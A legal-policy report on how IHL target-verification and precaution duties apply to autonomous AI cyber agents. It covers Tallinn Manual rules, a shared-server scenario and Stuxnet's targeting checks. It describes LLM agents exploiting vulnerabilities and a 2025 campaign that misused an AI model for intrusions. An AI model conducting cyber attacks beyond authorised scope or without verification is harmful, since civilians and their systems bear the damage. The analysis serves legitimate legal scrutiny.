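# Target verification and precautions for autonomous cyber agents

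## The duties of an attacker and the software now able to attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It requires anyone who attacks to check that the target is military, to limit the harm to civilians, and to stop if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm too great. Diplomats wrote these duties with artillery, ships and aircraft in mind. Armed forces now also fight through computer networks, and since about 2025 AI models have been able to run most of a break-in by themselves, from finding a machine to getting into it. The same duties apply when an attacker uses such software, but it is much less clear who should do the checking, and when.

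### When the law applies, and to whom

IHL applies only in armed conflict, which means fighting between states or sustained fighting that involves organised armed groups. It binds every side, whoever started the war, and courts can try individuals for serious violations. Outside armed conflict, hacking operations fall mainly under criminal law and the peacetime rules between states. A gang that locks up a hospital's computers in a country at peace commits a crime but does not breach IHL.

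The duty to take precautions covers all weapons and methods of warfare, including cyber operations, in both wars between states and civil wars, according to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Principle of precautions*, an online reference for lawyers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for international humanitarian law, takes the same view. Its legal adviser Noa Schreuer argued, in a statement included in CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, that existing law already governs armed forces' use of digital technology in war.

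Three rules provide most of the protection civilians have from attack. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. For example, a gun crew may shell an ammunition depot but not the block of flats across the road.

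Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A lookout on the roof of a full apartment building is a lawful target, but levelling the building to kill the lookout would break the rule.

Precautions are steps the attacker has to take. Before an air force bombs a railway bridge, its planners study recent photographs to confirm that the enemy army uses the bridge and pick an hour when no passenger train is due, and the pilot breaks off if one appears anyway. The duty concerns conduct rather than results. A force that bombs without looking has violated it even if the bridge happened to be empty, and a force that did everything it could may have complied even if it hit civilians by mistake. For software, somebody therefore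 has to be able to show what was checked before an attack, even if the software has a good record of hits.

### Article 57 and the meaning of "feasible"

The fullest statement of these precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations, including attacks, troop movements and other preparations for combat.

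The rest of the article sets out duties for those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and does not enjoy special protection, as a hospital does. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize incidental harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. The attacker must also give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. These duties apply only to an "attack", which the treaty defines as an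 act of violence against the adversary, and states disagree about which cyber operations meet that definition.

How much an attacker must do depends on what is "feasible", which lawyers take to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The law expects more checking from a headquarters that has planned a strike for a month than from a patrol under fire, which can check very little. No treaty prescribes a method, and the International cyber law: interactive toolkit notes that the standard evolves with time and experience. A new tool can therefore raise the standard as well as strain it. For example, a force that acquires a quick, reliable way to identify a network's owner will find it hard to argue that identification was not feasible.

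Queguiner, writing in a Red Cross journal, argues that the rules set clear standards of conduct despite their flexible wording, and that this flexibility reflects the fact that mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable in war. That seems right when an attacker made no effort to check the target or had no chance to. But the wording may still give an excuse to an attacker who could have waited another hour and did not.

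For attacks through networks, the toolkit suggests some precautions with no close counterpart in physical attacks. An attacker can assess how far military and civilian networks connect, estimate the secondary effects of disabling one of them, and identify the infrastructure that serves specially protected objects. These precautions differ from physical ones because harm to a network may spread through all its connections, whereas a bomb's blast has a limited range.

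### States outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, whose army is planning offensive cyber agents, signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. The core of Article 57 also applies to such states as customary international law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. Customary law binds every state, except possibly one that has objected persistently from the start.

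*Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), a chapter of the ICRC's large study of this unwritten law, concludes that state practice has made constant care and all feasible precautions against incidental harm customary duties in all armed conflicts. The chapter traces the idea to a 1907 convention on naval bombardment, under which a commander who had to fire at once on military targets in an undefended port was to "take all due measures" so that the town suffered as little as possible. It also notes that no state has entered a reservation to the constant-care paragraph of Article 57. The lack of reservations shows only what the treaty's members accept, so the case that the duty binds other states rests on the wider practice collected in the study.

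### The Tallinn Manual

No treaty spells out how Article 57 works for cyber operations, so government lawyers turn to the Tallinn Manual. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, invited a group of experts to examine how existing law applies to cyber warfare, and their manual came out in 2013. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the second edition followed in 2017 under the names of nineteen international lawyers and added the law of peacetime.

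In the introduction to *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, project director Schmitt says the book expresses opinions the experts gave in a personal capacity, not the views of NATO, the NATO centre or any state. Even so, people often take it for a NATO document, and the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, introduced it as the NATO centre's own analysis. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations commented unofficially on drafts at meetings in The Hague.

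States, not experts, make international law and interpret it with authority, so the Manual does not bind them. Its rules still carry weight because the experts adopted each one by consensus and all agreed that the rules reflect customary law, except where a rule expressly refers to a treaty. If they are right about a rule, states are bound by the custom it describes. Where the experts disagreed, the commentary under the rule sets out the competing positions, so it is useful even to a lawyer who rejects the majority's answer.

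The Tallinn Manual's age and thin evidence limit what it can settle about AI agents. Its rules on armed conflict come mainly from the first group of experts, which met between 2010 and 2012, and the second edition restates the law as of June 2016, years before a language model could run a cyber operation. Schmitt concedes that most state practice in this field is classified and that public statements of legal opinion are sparse. The evidence has improved only slightly since then. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states that have published a view on international law in cyberspace, fewer than one in five UN members.

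A third edition is in progress. The CCDCOE launched the project around 2021 and asked experts worldwide to propose revisions to reflect newer state practice. Michael Schmitt is directing it again and shares the general editorship with Marko Milanovic of the University of Reading. The Xiamen Academy of International Law's profile *Prof. Marko Milanovic* (2026) still described the work as ongoing in April 2026. For now, the 2017 text remains the version that states and scholars debate.

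### From scripted malware to agents

Software that attacks without an operator at the keyboard has existed for decades. One example is the worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its author fixes every instruction in advance, including which type of machine to look for and what action to carry out on what date. A worm may reach machines its author never thought of and do far more damage than the author wanted, but it will not form a new plan when the old one fails.

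In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in Las Vegas called the Cyber Grand Challenge. Competing machines found flaws in software, repaired their own copies and exploited their rivals', all without human help. They used techniques such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of odd input to see what breaks. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that these machines could handle only the file formats and types of flaw the contest specified, and that their methods did not carry over to the varied software and networks of the real world.

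In this report, an autonomous cyber agent is software that conducts cyber operations without a person choosing each step. Today it is usually a large language model with tools. The model has learned from vast amounts of text and code to produce more of both. It can only produce text, so developers wrap it in a program that runs a loop. The model receives instructions that state the goal and should also state the scope, meaning which systems it may act on and what it may do there. It writes a next step, such as a request to run a scanning tool, and the program runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result, revises its plan and writes the next step. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or somebody stops it.

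With scripted malware, a person had to write a description of the target into the code before release. An agent can start from a loose description ("the logistics network of this unit") and work out during the run which machines fit it. Its conclusion may be correct, but nobody could have reviewed it before release.

### What agents can do

Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's cyber research institute at West Point, describe rapid improvement in AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In 2024 researchers found that single agents built on GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of a set of known flaws when given each flaw's public description. The same agents did badly on flaws nobody had yet described. Within about a year, teams of specialised agents were exploiting previously unknown flaws more effectively. Models at first needed special software to guide them through the stages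 of an attack across several connected machines, but the leading models increasingly manage without it.

The first evidence from outside the laboratory came in September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic detected intruders using its model Claude to attack organisations. Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack, though it was not fully autonomous. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, against about thirty targets, and people did the rest. The campaign was espionage, and Article 57 did not govern it, but it shows that agents work against real networks. The attackers got into several networks at once despite failings in the model's reasoning, which is a warning about verification because an agent can gain access while being wrong about what it is doing.

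Dotterrer and colleagues also judge that current agents fall short of what real operations demand. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026, when agents broke into real organisations' systems during developers' tests. Agents may still be unreliable, but they can gain access to live systems.

There is reason to expect the change sooner in cyber operations than in other domains. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that AI has already made cyber operations faster and more autonomous. An AI system in a drone has to cope with cameras, weather and motors, but cyber operations are entirely digital, so an AI system conducting them avoids most of those difficulties.

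### Checking within a single run

Several people check the target of a planned air strike. One analyst proposes the target and another tests the evidence for it, a lawyer reviews the file, a commander approves the strike, and the crew can still call it off. This can take hours or weeks. Any of these people may catch an error the others missed, and the delay also helps because it gives new information time to arrive.

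An agent can compress that sequence into one run. It may find a system, infer its purpose and attack it a few steps later, with the same model proposing the target, checking it and approving the attack. If the model mistakes a hospital supplier's server for a military one, every later step may rely on that error. Some of the best evidence about a system is inside it, and the agent can read that evidence only after breaking in.

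Putting a person in the loop does not automatically restore what the compression removed. Maria Tolppa, a researcher at the CCDCOE, argues in the Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that human involvement matters only if the person has enough time, information, understanding and authority to reject what the system recommends. An officer who gets ten seconds and a confidence score has too little time and information to do that. But an armed force that makes the agent wait for a proper review at every step loses much of the speed it wanted from the agent. It therefore has to decide before the run begins when someone, or something, will establish whose system the agent has found.

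## What the Tallinn Manual requires before and during a cyber attack

Rules 114 to 120 of the Tallinn Manual apply Article 57 to cyber operations, paragraph by paragraph. They first appeared as Rules 52 to 58 in Schmitt (2013), *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, with a commentary that explains each rule, gives examples and records the experts' disagreements. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* renumbered all the rules and modified several, and the numbers used here are from that edition. The experts' examples and disagreements are from 2013 unless marked 2017, and the later commentary may differ in detail.

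### Constant care (Rule 114)

Rule 114 applies the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) to everyone involved in hostilities that include cyber operations. No treaty defines "constant care", but the Tallinn Manual interprets it as a duty to stay alert to the operation's effects on civilians and to try to avoid unnecessary ones. This requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation, so a team that maps a network in March and attacks it in May without checking it again has probably breached the duty.

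The Tallinn Manual also advises mission planners to have technical specialists available, where feasible, to help judge whether the precautions are adequate. Cyber operations are complex and very likely to affect civilian systems, and the officers who approve them sometimes have a limited understanding of their effects. In its 2021 position paper, *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, the German Government says such expertise is of key importance throughout mission planning. A specialist who joins only for the final approval can still assess whether the tool works, but has little time left to find out who else uses the target machine.

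### Verification and doubt (Rules 115 and 102)

Rule 115 applies the verification duty in Article 57(2)(a)(i) to those who plan or decide upon a cyber attack, which may include the operator carrying it out. The experts reasoned that an operator who can see what the target is and call off the attack is in a position to decide, and so must also verify the target. An operator who merely delivers a tool to a predetermined address, without knowing what is there, has to do only what is feasible from that position. Anyone who learns something that casts doubt on the target must act on it. In one of the experts' examples, a team has mapped the network, identified the target system and is waiting for authorisation. An operator who is still watching the network must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible.

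Mapping a network means working out which machines it contains, how they connect and what they do. The Tallinn Manual names this as a possible precaution because it lets an attacker estimate the effects on civilians. Mapping is not always feasible, since it may reveal the coming attack and give the defender time to block it. Even then, if the attacker cannot get reliable information about a system, the decision-maker may have to call off the attack, or must limit it to the components that the available information shows to be military. An agent would break that limit if it moved from a verified machine to neighbouring ones by guessing that they were military too.

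The experts disagreed about how much mapping an attack on a warship requires. At sea and in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions instead of all feasible ones. Most of the experts concluded that the attacker need not map the whole infrastructure the ship belongs to, even if it could. A minority, whose view the ICRC shared, saw no practical difference between the two standards and would have required every measure that was technically possible and militarily feasible.

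Rule 102 covers doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a library, a business or a civilian internet service, is in military use. Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that it is not. Most of the experts considered this presumption customary law, but others objected that it shifts the burden of proof from the defender to the attacker. Every rule needed consensus, so Rule 102 provides only that an attacker may conclude that the object is in military use "following a careful assessment". The disagreement matters most for states outside the treaty, such as the United States. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives* records that some of these states accept the treaty's definition of a military objective as customary law. Accepting that definition does not commit them to the presumption.

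A careful assessment must produce information that would lead a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy is using the object for military purposes, but it need not produce certainty. The commander should consider how credible and recent the information is, whether the enemy may have planted it, and whether analysts may have misread it. Anyone who later reviews the decision must judge it by what the attacker could reasonably have known at the time with its own means of gathering intelligence, though a lack of means does not justify attacking on a guess.

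The experts illustrated this with a university computer system that, according to an informant, the enemy's military is using. If the planners cannot confirm that the military is using it now, they may take only measures short of attack. Current use matters because a civilian system that soldiers have used becomes civilian again when they stop, unless the attacker has good reason to think they will return.

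### Choice of means (Rule 116)

An attacker who has found a lawful target must still look for the least harmful way to attack it. Rule 116, which is based on Article 57(2)(a)(ii), requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics, even if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The attacker must consider conventional weapons such as bombs as well as cyber operations, but does not have to accept a smaller military advantage to reduce that harm.

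Suppose an attacker plans to use an employee's thumb drive to get malware into a closed military network. The experts would have the attacker consider whether the employee might also plug the drive into a computer connected to civilian networks, and whether different malware would do less damage there. The German Government says planners might consider including a way to deactivate the tool and configuring it to affect only the intended target. It adds that armed forces usually tailor such tools to one target, so these precautions may overlap with the legal review of a new weapon.

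Germany also distinguishes between how far malware spreads and what it damages. A virus designed to spread its harmful effects uncontrollably is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, but malware that spreads widely through civilian systems and damages only one military target respects the principle of distinction. This seems right as law, but it is reassuring only if the malware's developers have correctly predicted what it will do on machines they have never seen.

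Rule 112 restricts the choice further when military and civilian computers share infrastructure. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of two military servers in a large data centre that mainly serves civilians. Overheating them by shutting down the cooling of the entire data centre is unlawful if the attacker could have shut down only the cooling of the clusters that hold them, even if the damage to the civilian servers would have been proportionate.

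### Proportionality and indirect effects (Rules 113 and 117)

Rule 113 is the general ban on attacks expected to do excessive harm to civilians. Rule 117, drawn from Article 57(2)(a)(iii), makes compliance a continuing personal duty of those who plan or decide upon the attack. A cyber operator who discovers during an attack that the harm will be excessive must end it.

International law does not define "excessive". Planners must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, not civilian casualties against enemy ones. Most of the experts accepted that even extensive harm may be lawful if the advantage is great enough, although an ICRC commentary on the treaty states the opposite. Slight harm may be unlawful if the advantage is negligible. Planners consider the advantage of the attack as a whole. If a cyber attack blinds an air defence radar during a bombing raid, they weigh the harm from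 the cyber attack against what the whole raid should achieve.

Much of the harm from a cyber attack may be indirect. The experts borrowed a definition from US military doctrine, under which direct effects are the immediate consequences of an attack, and indirect effects are delayed or displaced consequences produced by intermediate events. If an attacker disrupts satellite navigation and ships or aircraft that rely on it have accidents, those accidents count as collateral damage. Damage to civilian computers also counts if the attacker should have expected the malware to reach them, but not if someone carried it there in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear never count, however many people feel them.

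The experts disagreed about how to treat uncertain harm. A minority held that the less likely the harm, the less military advantage an attacker needs to justify the risk. The majority held that harm counts in full if the attacker reasonably expects it and does not count at all if it is speculative. The majority's view is hard to apply to estimates that come as probabilities. A one-in-four chance of disabling a hospital's records might count in full or not at all, depending on whether a lawyer considers the harm expected or speculative.

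The experts also disagreed about an attacker who decides not to map a network because doing so might help the enemy strike back. A minority would have let the attacker count the protection of its own capabilities when weighing proportionality. The majority would have considered that protection only when deciding which precautions are feasible. The majority's position is safer because the minority's would let an attacker use secrecy both to excuse not looking for civilians and to outweigh the harm to them.

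Cyber attacks can also cause harm across borders through networks. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 28* considers an attack on a military command system that might also affect many universities in a country outside the war. Planners then have to consider both proportionality and the law of neutrality, which protects states that are not taking part in the war.

### Choice of targets (Rule 118)

Article 57(3) and Rule 118 require an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value to pick the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of an attacker who wants to disrupt the enemy's command and control. The attacker could target the electrical grid that powers the enemy's communications, causing considerable harm to civilians, or target the command network directly. It must choose the network if attacking it is practical and would give a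 comparable, though not necessarily identical, military advantage.

A substantial majority of the experts regarded this duty as customary international law, but a minority did not. The experts therefore worded Rule 118 to address only states that have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined, so the duty binds it only if the majority was right.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack (Rule 119)

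Rule 119 follows Article 57(2)(b) and requires those who plan, approve or execute a cyber attack to call it off if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. They are unlikely to notice either problem without monitoring the attack, so the experts derived a duty to monitor it for as long as feasible. If an attack will be hard to monitor, its planners must scrutinize it more closely beforehand.

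In the commentary's main example, State A has hidden malicious code in State B's military communications network before a war. After the war begins, A's commanders approve its activation. A component of the code then detects that B has recently connected its emergency services to the same network. A must suspend the attack until it is satisfied, for instance through further reconnaissance, that the harm would be proportionate. In this example the software detects the change, but people decide how to respond. They could not make that decision for an agent they had released and could no longer contact.

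### Warnings (Rule 120)

The duty to warn in Article 57(2)(c) and Rule 120 covers attacks that may "affect" the civilian population. Most of the experts limited this to attacks that put civilians at risk of injury or death, so an attacker who damages civilian computers without endangering anyone need not warn. A minority read "affect" more broadly, reasoning that the law requires attackers to spare civilians in general.

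The warning has to reach people in time for them to act on it, but the attacker need not use the best channel. An attacker targeting an internet provider with both military and civilian customers may warn of the attack through the national news media instead of messaging every customer. It may also warn the enemy's government if it can reasonably expect the government to pass the warning on.

In practice, the duty to warn will rarely change a cyber attack. Many such attacks need surprise, because a defender who has been warned may find and remove the tool, and the experts thought warnings were unlikely to be feasible. They did allow for general warnings, for example that the attacker will target power stations in military use somewhere in the country.

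### Whether loss of function is an attack

Rule 113 and Rules 115 to 120 apply only to attacks. Schmitt therefore argues in *Wired Warfare 3.0* that the protection of civilians depends on two unresolved debates, one about the meaning of "attack" and one about data.

Under Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if the attacker should reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. An operation is violent because of its consequences, so manipulating a dam's control system to release water that destroys a village is an attack, even if the control system itself is unharmed. An operation that a firewall stops is still an attack if it would otherwise have caused such harm. Espionage is not an attack, and neither is emailing enemy civilians to urge surrender.

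The definition gives no clear answer when an operation stops a system from working but breaks nothing. In 2013 most of the experts accepted loss of function as damage if the owner would have to replace physical components. Those experts were split over cases where reinstalling the operating system would be enough, and only a few of the group would have included cases where the owner only had to restore data. In a 2017 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schmitt reported that the majority view covered infrastructure left permanently inoperative or in need of significant repair. The group still disagreed about operations that make it necessary to reload an operating system, or that delete data a system needs to work.

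States have not agreed on what counts as a cyber attack either. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that 32 states had published an interpretation of IHL for cyber operations by the end of 2025. Some limit attacks to physical harm, others include loss of function, and some call for further study. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* reproduces many of the statements.

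| State | Is loss of function without physical damage an attack? |
|---|---|
| Denmark (2023) | No. It requires injury, death or physical damage, which may be a foreseeable secondary effect |
| Israel (2020) | No, unless physical damage causes the loss of function or is expected to follow from it |
| Germany (2021) | It can be, but intruding into a network and copying data are not attacks |
| France (2019) | Yes, even if temporary, where the adversary has to act to restore the system |
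| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes, even if temporary and reversible, as when ransomware encrypts files |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes, for networks and electronic systems |
| Italy (2021) | Yes, where it disrupts critical infrastructure |
| New Zealand (2020) | Yes, if equivalent to what a physical attack would cause |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No explicit answer. The effects must be the same as or similar to those of a physical attack |
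| United States (2016) | No fixed line. States should consider the nature and scope of the effects, among other things |
| Switzerland (2021) | Not yet clear |

Israel argues that the legal concept of an attack has always involved physical damage, and that this is why nobody treated economic sanctions, psychological warfare or certain kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. It accepts that cutting the power at a military airfield may be an attack if an aircraft is expected to crash as a result, but says the loss of power alone would not be enough.

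Ireland argues that the narrow reading conflicts with the purpose of the treaties, because it would let a force disable a civilian electricity, banking or communications network without triggering essential rules that protect civilians. The ICRC agrees that an operation designed to disable a computer is an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or code.

The words "acts of violence" do not settle which reading is right, since both sides already look to an operation's effects. The treaty's definition of a military objective gives the wider reading some support, because it mentions neutralising an object as well as destroying it. But the wider reading needs a lower limit, or every brief outage would become an attack. Costa Rica's definition has no such limit. France's test is whether the adversary has to repair or reinstall something, and it does not count an operation that only floods a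 propaganda website with traffic until it becomes unavailable.

### Whether data is an object

The law prohibits attacks on civilian objects. A force that erases a pension database has attacked one if the database counts as an object; otherwise, it may have damaged nothing that the rule protects. The dispute concerns only data whose loss causes no physical harm. *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare* (Gill, 2021) says that destroying hospital patients' medical records would count as an attack regardless, because of the likely physical effects.

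Most of the Tallinn experts considered data intangible and therefore not an object. As Schmitt reported in 2017, they also said that treating data as an object would prohibit many common wartime operations, including most psychological operations against civilian information systems. A minority replied that the majority's view would let an enemy erase school databases or important pension data. Gill lists more data that might go unprotected, including property records, birth and marriage records, and bank accounts that become permanently inaccessible.

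Schmitt sees merit in both views. The majority's practical objection is to protecting all data, and it does not rule out protecting some. Biggio and Kastelic therefore describe the expansive position as protecting essential civilian data, though someone would still have to decide which data are essential. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 12* examines essential civilian data separately from military data and propaganda.

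Brazil has asked for further reflection on whether civilian data is a civilian object, and Switzerland says protecting data is a challenge when there is no physical damage. Germany includes harmful effects on stored information in its definition of a cyber attack. Israel requires physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, so deleting data without physical consequences does not qualify.

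The two disputes overlap, because a computer that loses the data it needs may stop working. States that treat loss of function as an attack therefore already protect much civilian data indirectly. The dispute over data matters most for records whose loss would not stop a computer from working, such as an old land register that people consult only when they disagree about a boundary.

### Below the threshold of attack

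The duty of constant care in Rule 114 covers hostilities as a whole, so it applies even to operations that are not attacks. According to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, the duty becomes more demanding as the risk to civilians grows. A force that breaks into a civilian network to prepare for a later strike must therefore take care not to disable the network by accident.

Some limits apply even to operations that are not attacks. The United States holds that such an operation must still be "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war" if it seizes or destroys enemy property. Medical services, humanitarian relief and some other activities have special protection, and Schmitt notes that this may make such an operation against them unlawful.

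Constant care is a weaker safeguard than the rules on attack. It requires no particular check and has no proportionality test, so a breach is harder to show. States may also disagree about which operations it covers. Israel says that the targeting rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality apply only to attacks, but it does not make clear whether those precautions include constant care.

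### A rented server with a clinic on it

Suppose two states are at war. One side's army rents space on a commercial hosting company's server to schedule deliveries of fuel and ammunition. The same server runs a civilian clinic's appointment system. Software divides the server into compartments, so each customer has what looks like a separate computer. The other side wants to stop the deliveries for a week at the start of an offensive.

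Before anyone chooses a weapon, the analysts must establish who uses the server. Its network address may identify only the hosting company, an ordinary civilian business, so Rule 102 requires a careful assessment. The analysts need recent and reliable evidence that the army's schedules run on this server. If they have it, the server is a military objective even though the clinic also uses it, because Rule 101 treats any object in both civilian and military use as military. The hosting company's other servers do not become targets.

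The technical advisers then have to find out who else uses the machine and whether the attacker can disable the army's compartment alone. The experts considered an attack on a shared system unlawful whenever the attacker could have struck its military components separately. If that is possible here, the attacker may not shut down the whole machine, even if the clinic would suffer little harm. Rule 116 also supports this restriction.

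If the compartments cannot be separated, the planners need to know what the clinic does. A physiotherapy practice with a paper diary would be inconvenienced for a week, which does not count under Rule 113. If a dialysis clinic cannot work out which patients are due, people may become seriously ill, and the planners should expect that indirect effect. A network specialist may not know this, so somebody has to ask a person who understands the clinic's work. The commander needs the answer before approving the attack, because Rule 117 requires the commander to weigh the harm against what a week without deliveries would contribute to the offensive.

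The commander also has to consider other targets. If the army sends out its delivery orders from a computer on a military base, and disabling that computer would cause a similar delay, Rule 118 requires the attacker to choose it. The attacker has to consider a warning under Rule 120 only if patients are at risk, and would probably argue that a warning would let the army move its schedules elsewhere.

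During the attack, whoever can observe the machine must keep watching it. The army may cancel its contract, or the hosting company may move the clinic or the army to different hardware. If the operator learns that only civilians are left on the server, Rule 119 requires the operator to stop the attack, which is possible only if the planners built in a way to stop the tool. An agent might be the first to detect such a change, after the people who approved the attack have moved on to other work.

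Article 58 also requires the army that rented the server to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks as far as feasible, for example by keeping military systems apart from civilian ones. The army may not use medical facilities as a shield, and the experts thought it reasonable to extend that ban to medical computer systems. If the army stores its schedules with the clinic's appointments to deter an attack, the attacker is still bound by all its own duties.

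All this assumes that the operation is an attack. Whether it is one depends on what it does to the server and on which states' interpretation of "attack" is correct.

| What the attacker does | If only physical harm counts (Denmark, Israel) | If loss of function also counts (France, Costa Rica, the ICRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins the hardware | An attack | An attack |
| Disables the operating system, which the host must reinstall | Not an attack, unless patients can be expected to come to harm | An attack, and the clinic's loss of its system counts as harm to civilians |
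| Deletes the delivery schedules but leaves the server running | Not an attack, with the same exception | An attack if the scheduling service stops working |
| Copies the schedules | Not an attack | Not an attack |

The dispute over data matters if the deletion also wipes out the clinic's bookings. If civilian data is an object, the commander has to weigh the lost bookings as damage, even if every patient is treated on time. If it is not, the commander has to weigh only the consequences of losing them, such as missed treatment or, on the wider reading of "attack", a booking system that no longer works. The clinic's special protection may still make it unlawful to target the bookings deliberately.

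The narrow reading becomes circular when the attacker disables the operating system. The operation is an attack only if the attacker should expect harm to patients, but the attacker may not know whether there are any until it has looked for other users of the server. Rule 115 requires it to look only if the operation is an attack. A force that never looked could therefore claim that it had expected no injuries and had nothing to verify. Rule 114 offers a way out because its duty of constant care applies before anyone knows whether the operation will be an attack, so planners must ask at the outset who else uses the server.

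## Stuxnet: a target description written into the code

An attacker who cannot watch an attack can write a description of the target into the weapon, so that it does no damage elsewhere. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and was found by security researchers in 2010. People decided in advance what the worm should look for, and it attacked whatever matched without further human input.

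### What happened at Natanz

The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm in June 2010. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical study by the antivirus company Symantec, dates the earliest sample to June 2009. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis by a specialist in industrial control systems, reports that someone had submitted an older version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but that no antivirus company understood it at the time.

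The plant spins uranium gas in fast, fragile centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Small computers called industrial controllers run the valves and motors that keep the speed and pressure steady. Stuxnet changed the programs on these controllers and hid the changes from the plant's engineers. The early version raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and the later one varied their speed. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the machines out gradually. Destroying them all at once would have achieved little more, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock.

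The damage remains uncertain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack* (2012), an interview with a former White House counterterrorism chief, gives a figure of nearly a thousand damaged centrifuges. Iran admitted problems with only a limited number. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a research group that follows nuclear programmes, replied that international inspectors' data implied far more serious disruption, if Stuxnet did strike Natanz. But Roscini, in *Military Objectives in Cyber Warfare*, points out that ordinary equipment faults could also explain why Iran stopped feeding uranium into thousands of centrifuges.

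Clarke told the magazine that the United States carried out the attack, perhaps with minor help from Israel. The White House declined to comment.

### How the code recognised its target

According to Clarke, the worm checked whether a network ran industrial control software, whether Siemens had made that software, whether it was one particular Siemens package, and whether it controlled motors from either of two manufacturers. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) adds that the worm checked whether the equipment was running in the range known for the Natanz centrifuges. If a machine failed any check, the worm withheld its payload, the part of the code that does the damage.

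These checks required extensive preparation. Kaminska and colleagues report that a mole visited Natanz several times to collect details of its systems, and that the attackers revised the code several times before launching it. Symantec inferred that they also needed a replica of the plant's control equipment for testing. It estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers.

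Other features limited how far the worm could spread. It copied itself between computers on the same network or through USB sticks, and never tried random internet addresses. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. The worm also stopped infecting new machines after a set date, which was 4 July 2009 for the 2007 version and 24 June 2012 for the later versions.

### The duties these features would have served

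If IHL had applied, the checks in the code would have helped the attackers meet the verification duty. But people had already done the most important part by studying the plant and judging that machines with this configuration belonged to the target. The worm could only confirm that it had found this configuration. If Iran had secretly built a second plant with identical equipment, the worm could have attacked it even though nobody had verified that plant.

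The duty to choose the least harmful means also favours Stuxnet over bombing Natanz, because bombs might have killed the people working there, whereas the worm broke machines. The attackers' choice of delivery method is harder to assess. According to Kaminska and colleagues, they first had the mole bring the worm into the plant on a USB stick, then switched to infecting five outside contractors, which let it escape. If they could still have used the mole, Rule 116 would have favoured doing so. Langner infers from the later version's copying routines that the attackers had lost physical access to a trusted carrier, in which case the safer method was no longer feasible.

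The expiry date and the limits on copying belong under the duty to minimise incidental harm. The versions of Stuxnet that spread around the world were not due to expire until June 2012, so the expiry mechanism may have worked as its designers intended, and their mistake, if they made one, was to allow three years. Clarke, however, believes the expiry date failed, perhaps because computers running pirated software often have their clocks set wrong. A January 2011 Good Morning America article says the designers took such controls less seriously than the attack itself, but the 2009 expiry date it gives belonged to the older version.

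Stuxnet was weakest on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Langner found nothing in the worm that could disable the malicious code once it was on a controller, so the attackers had no technical means of calling off the attack, though they could have stopped sending new attack routines. They lost their remaining online control in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the worm's connections to their servers. If they had then learned that the target was unlawful, they could have done little except tell the plant how to clean its controllers.

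### How far the worm spread

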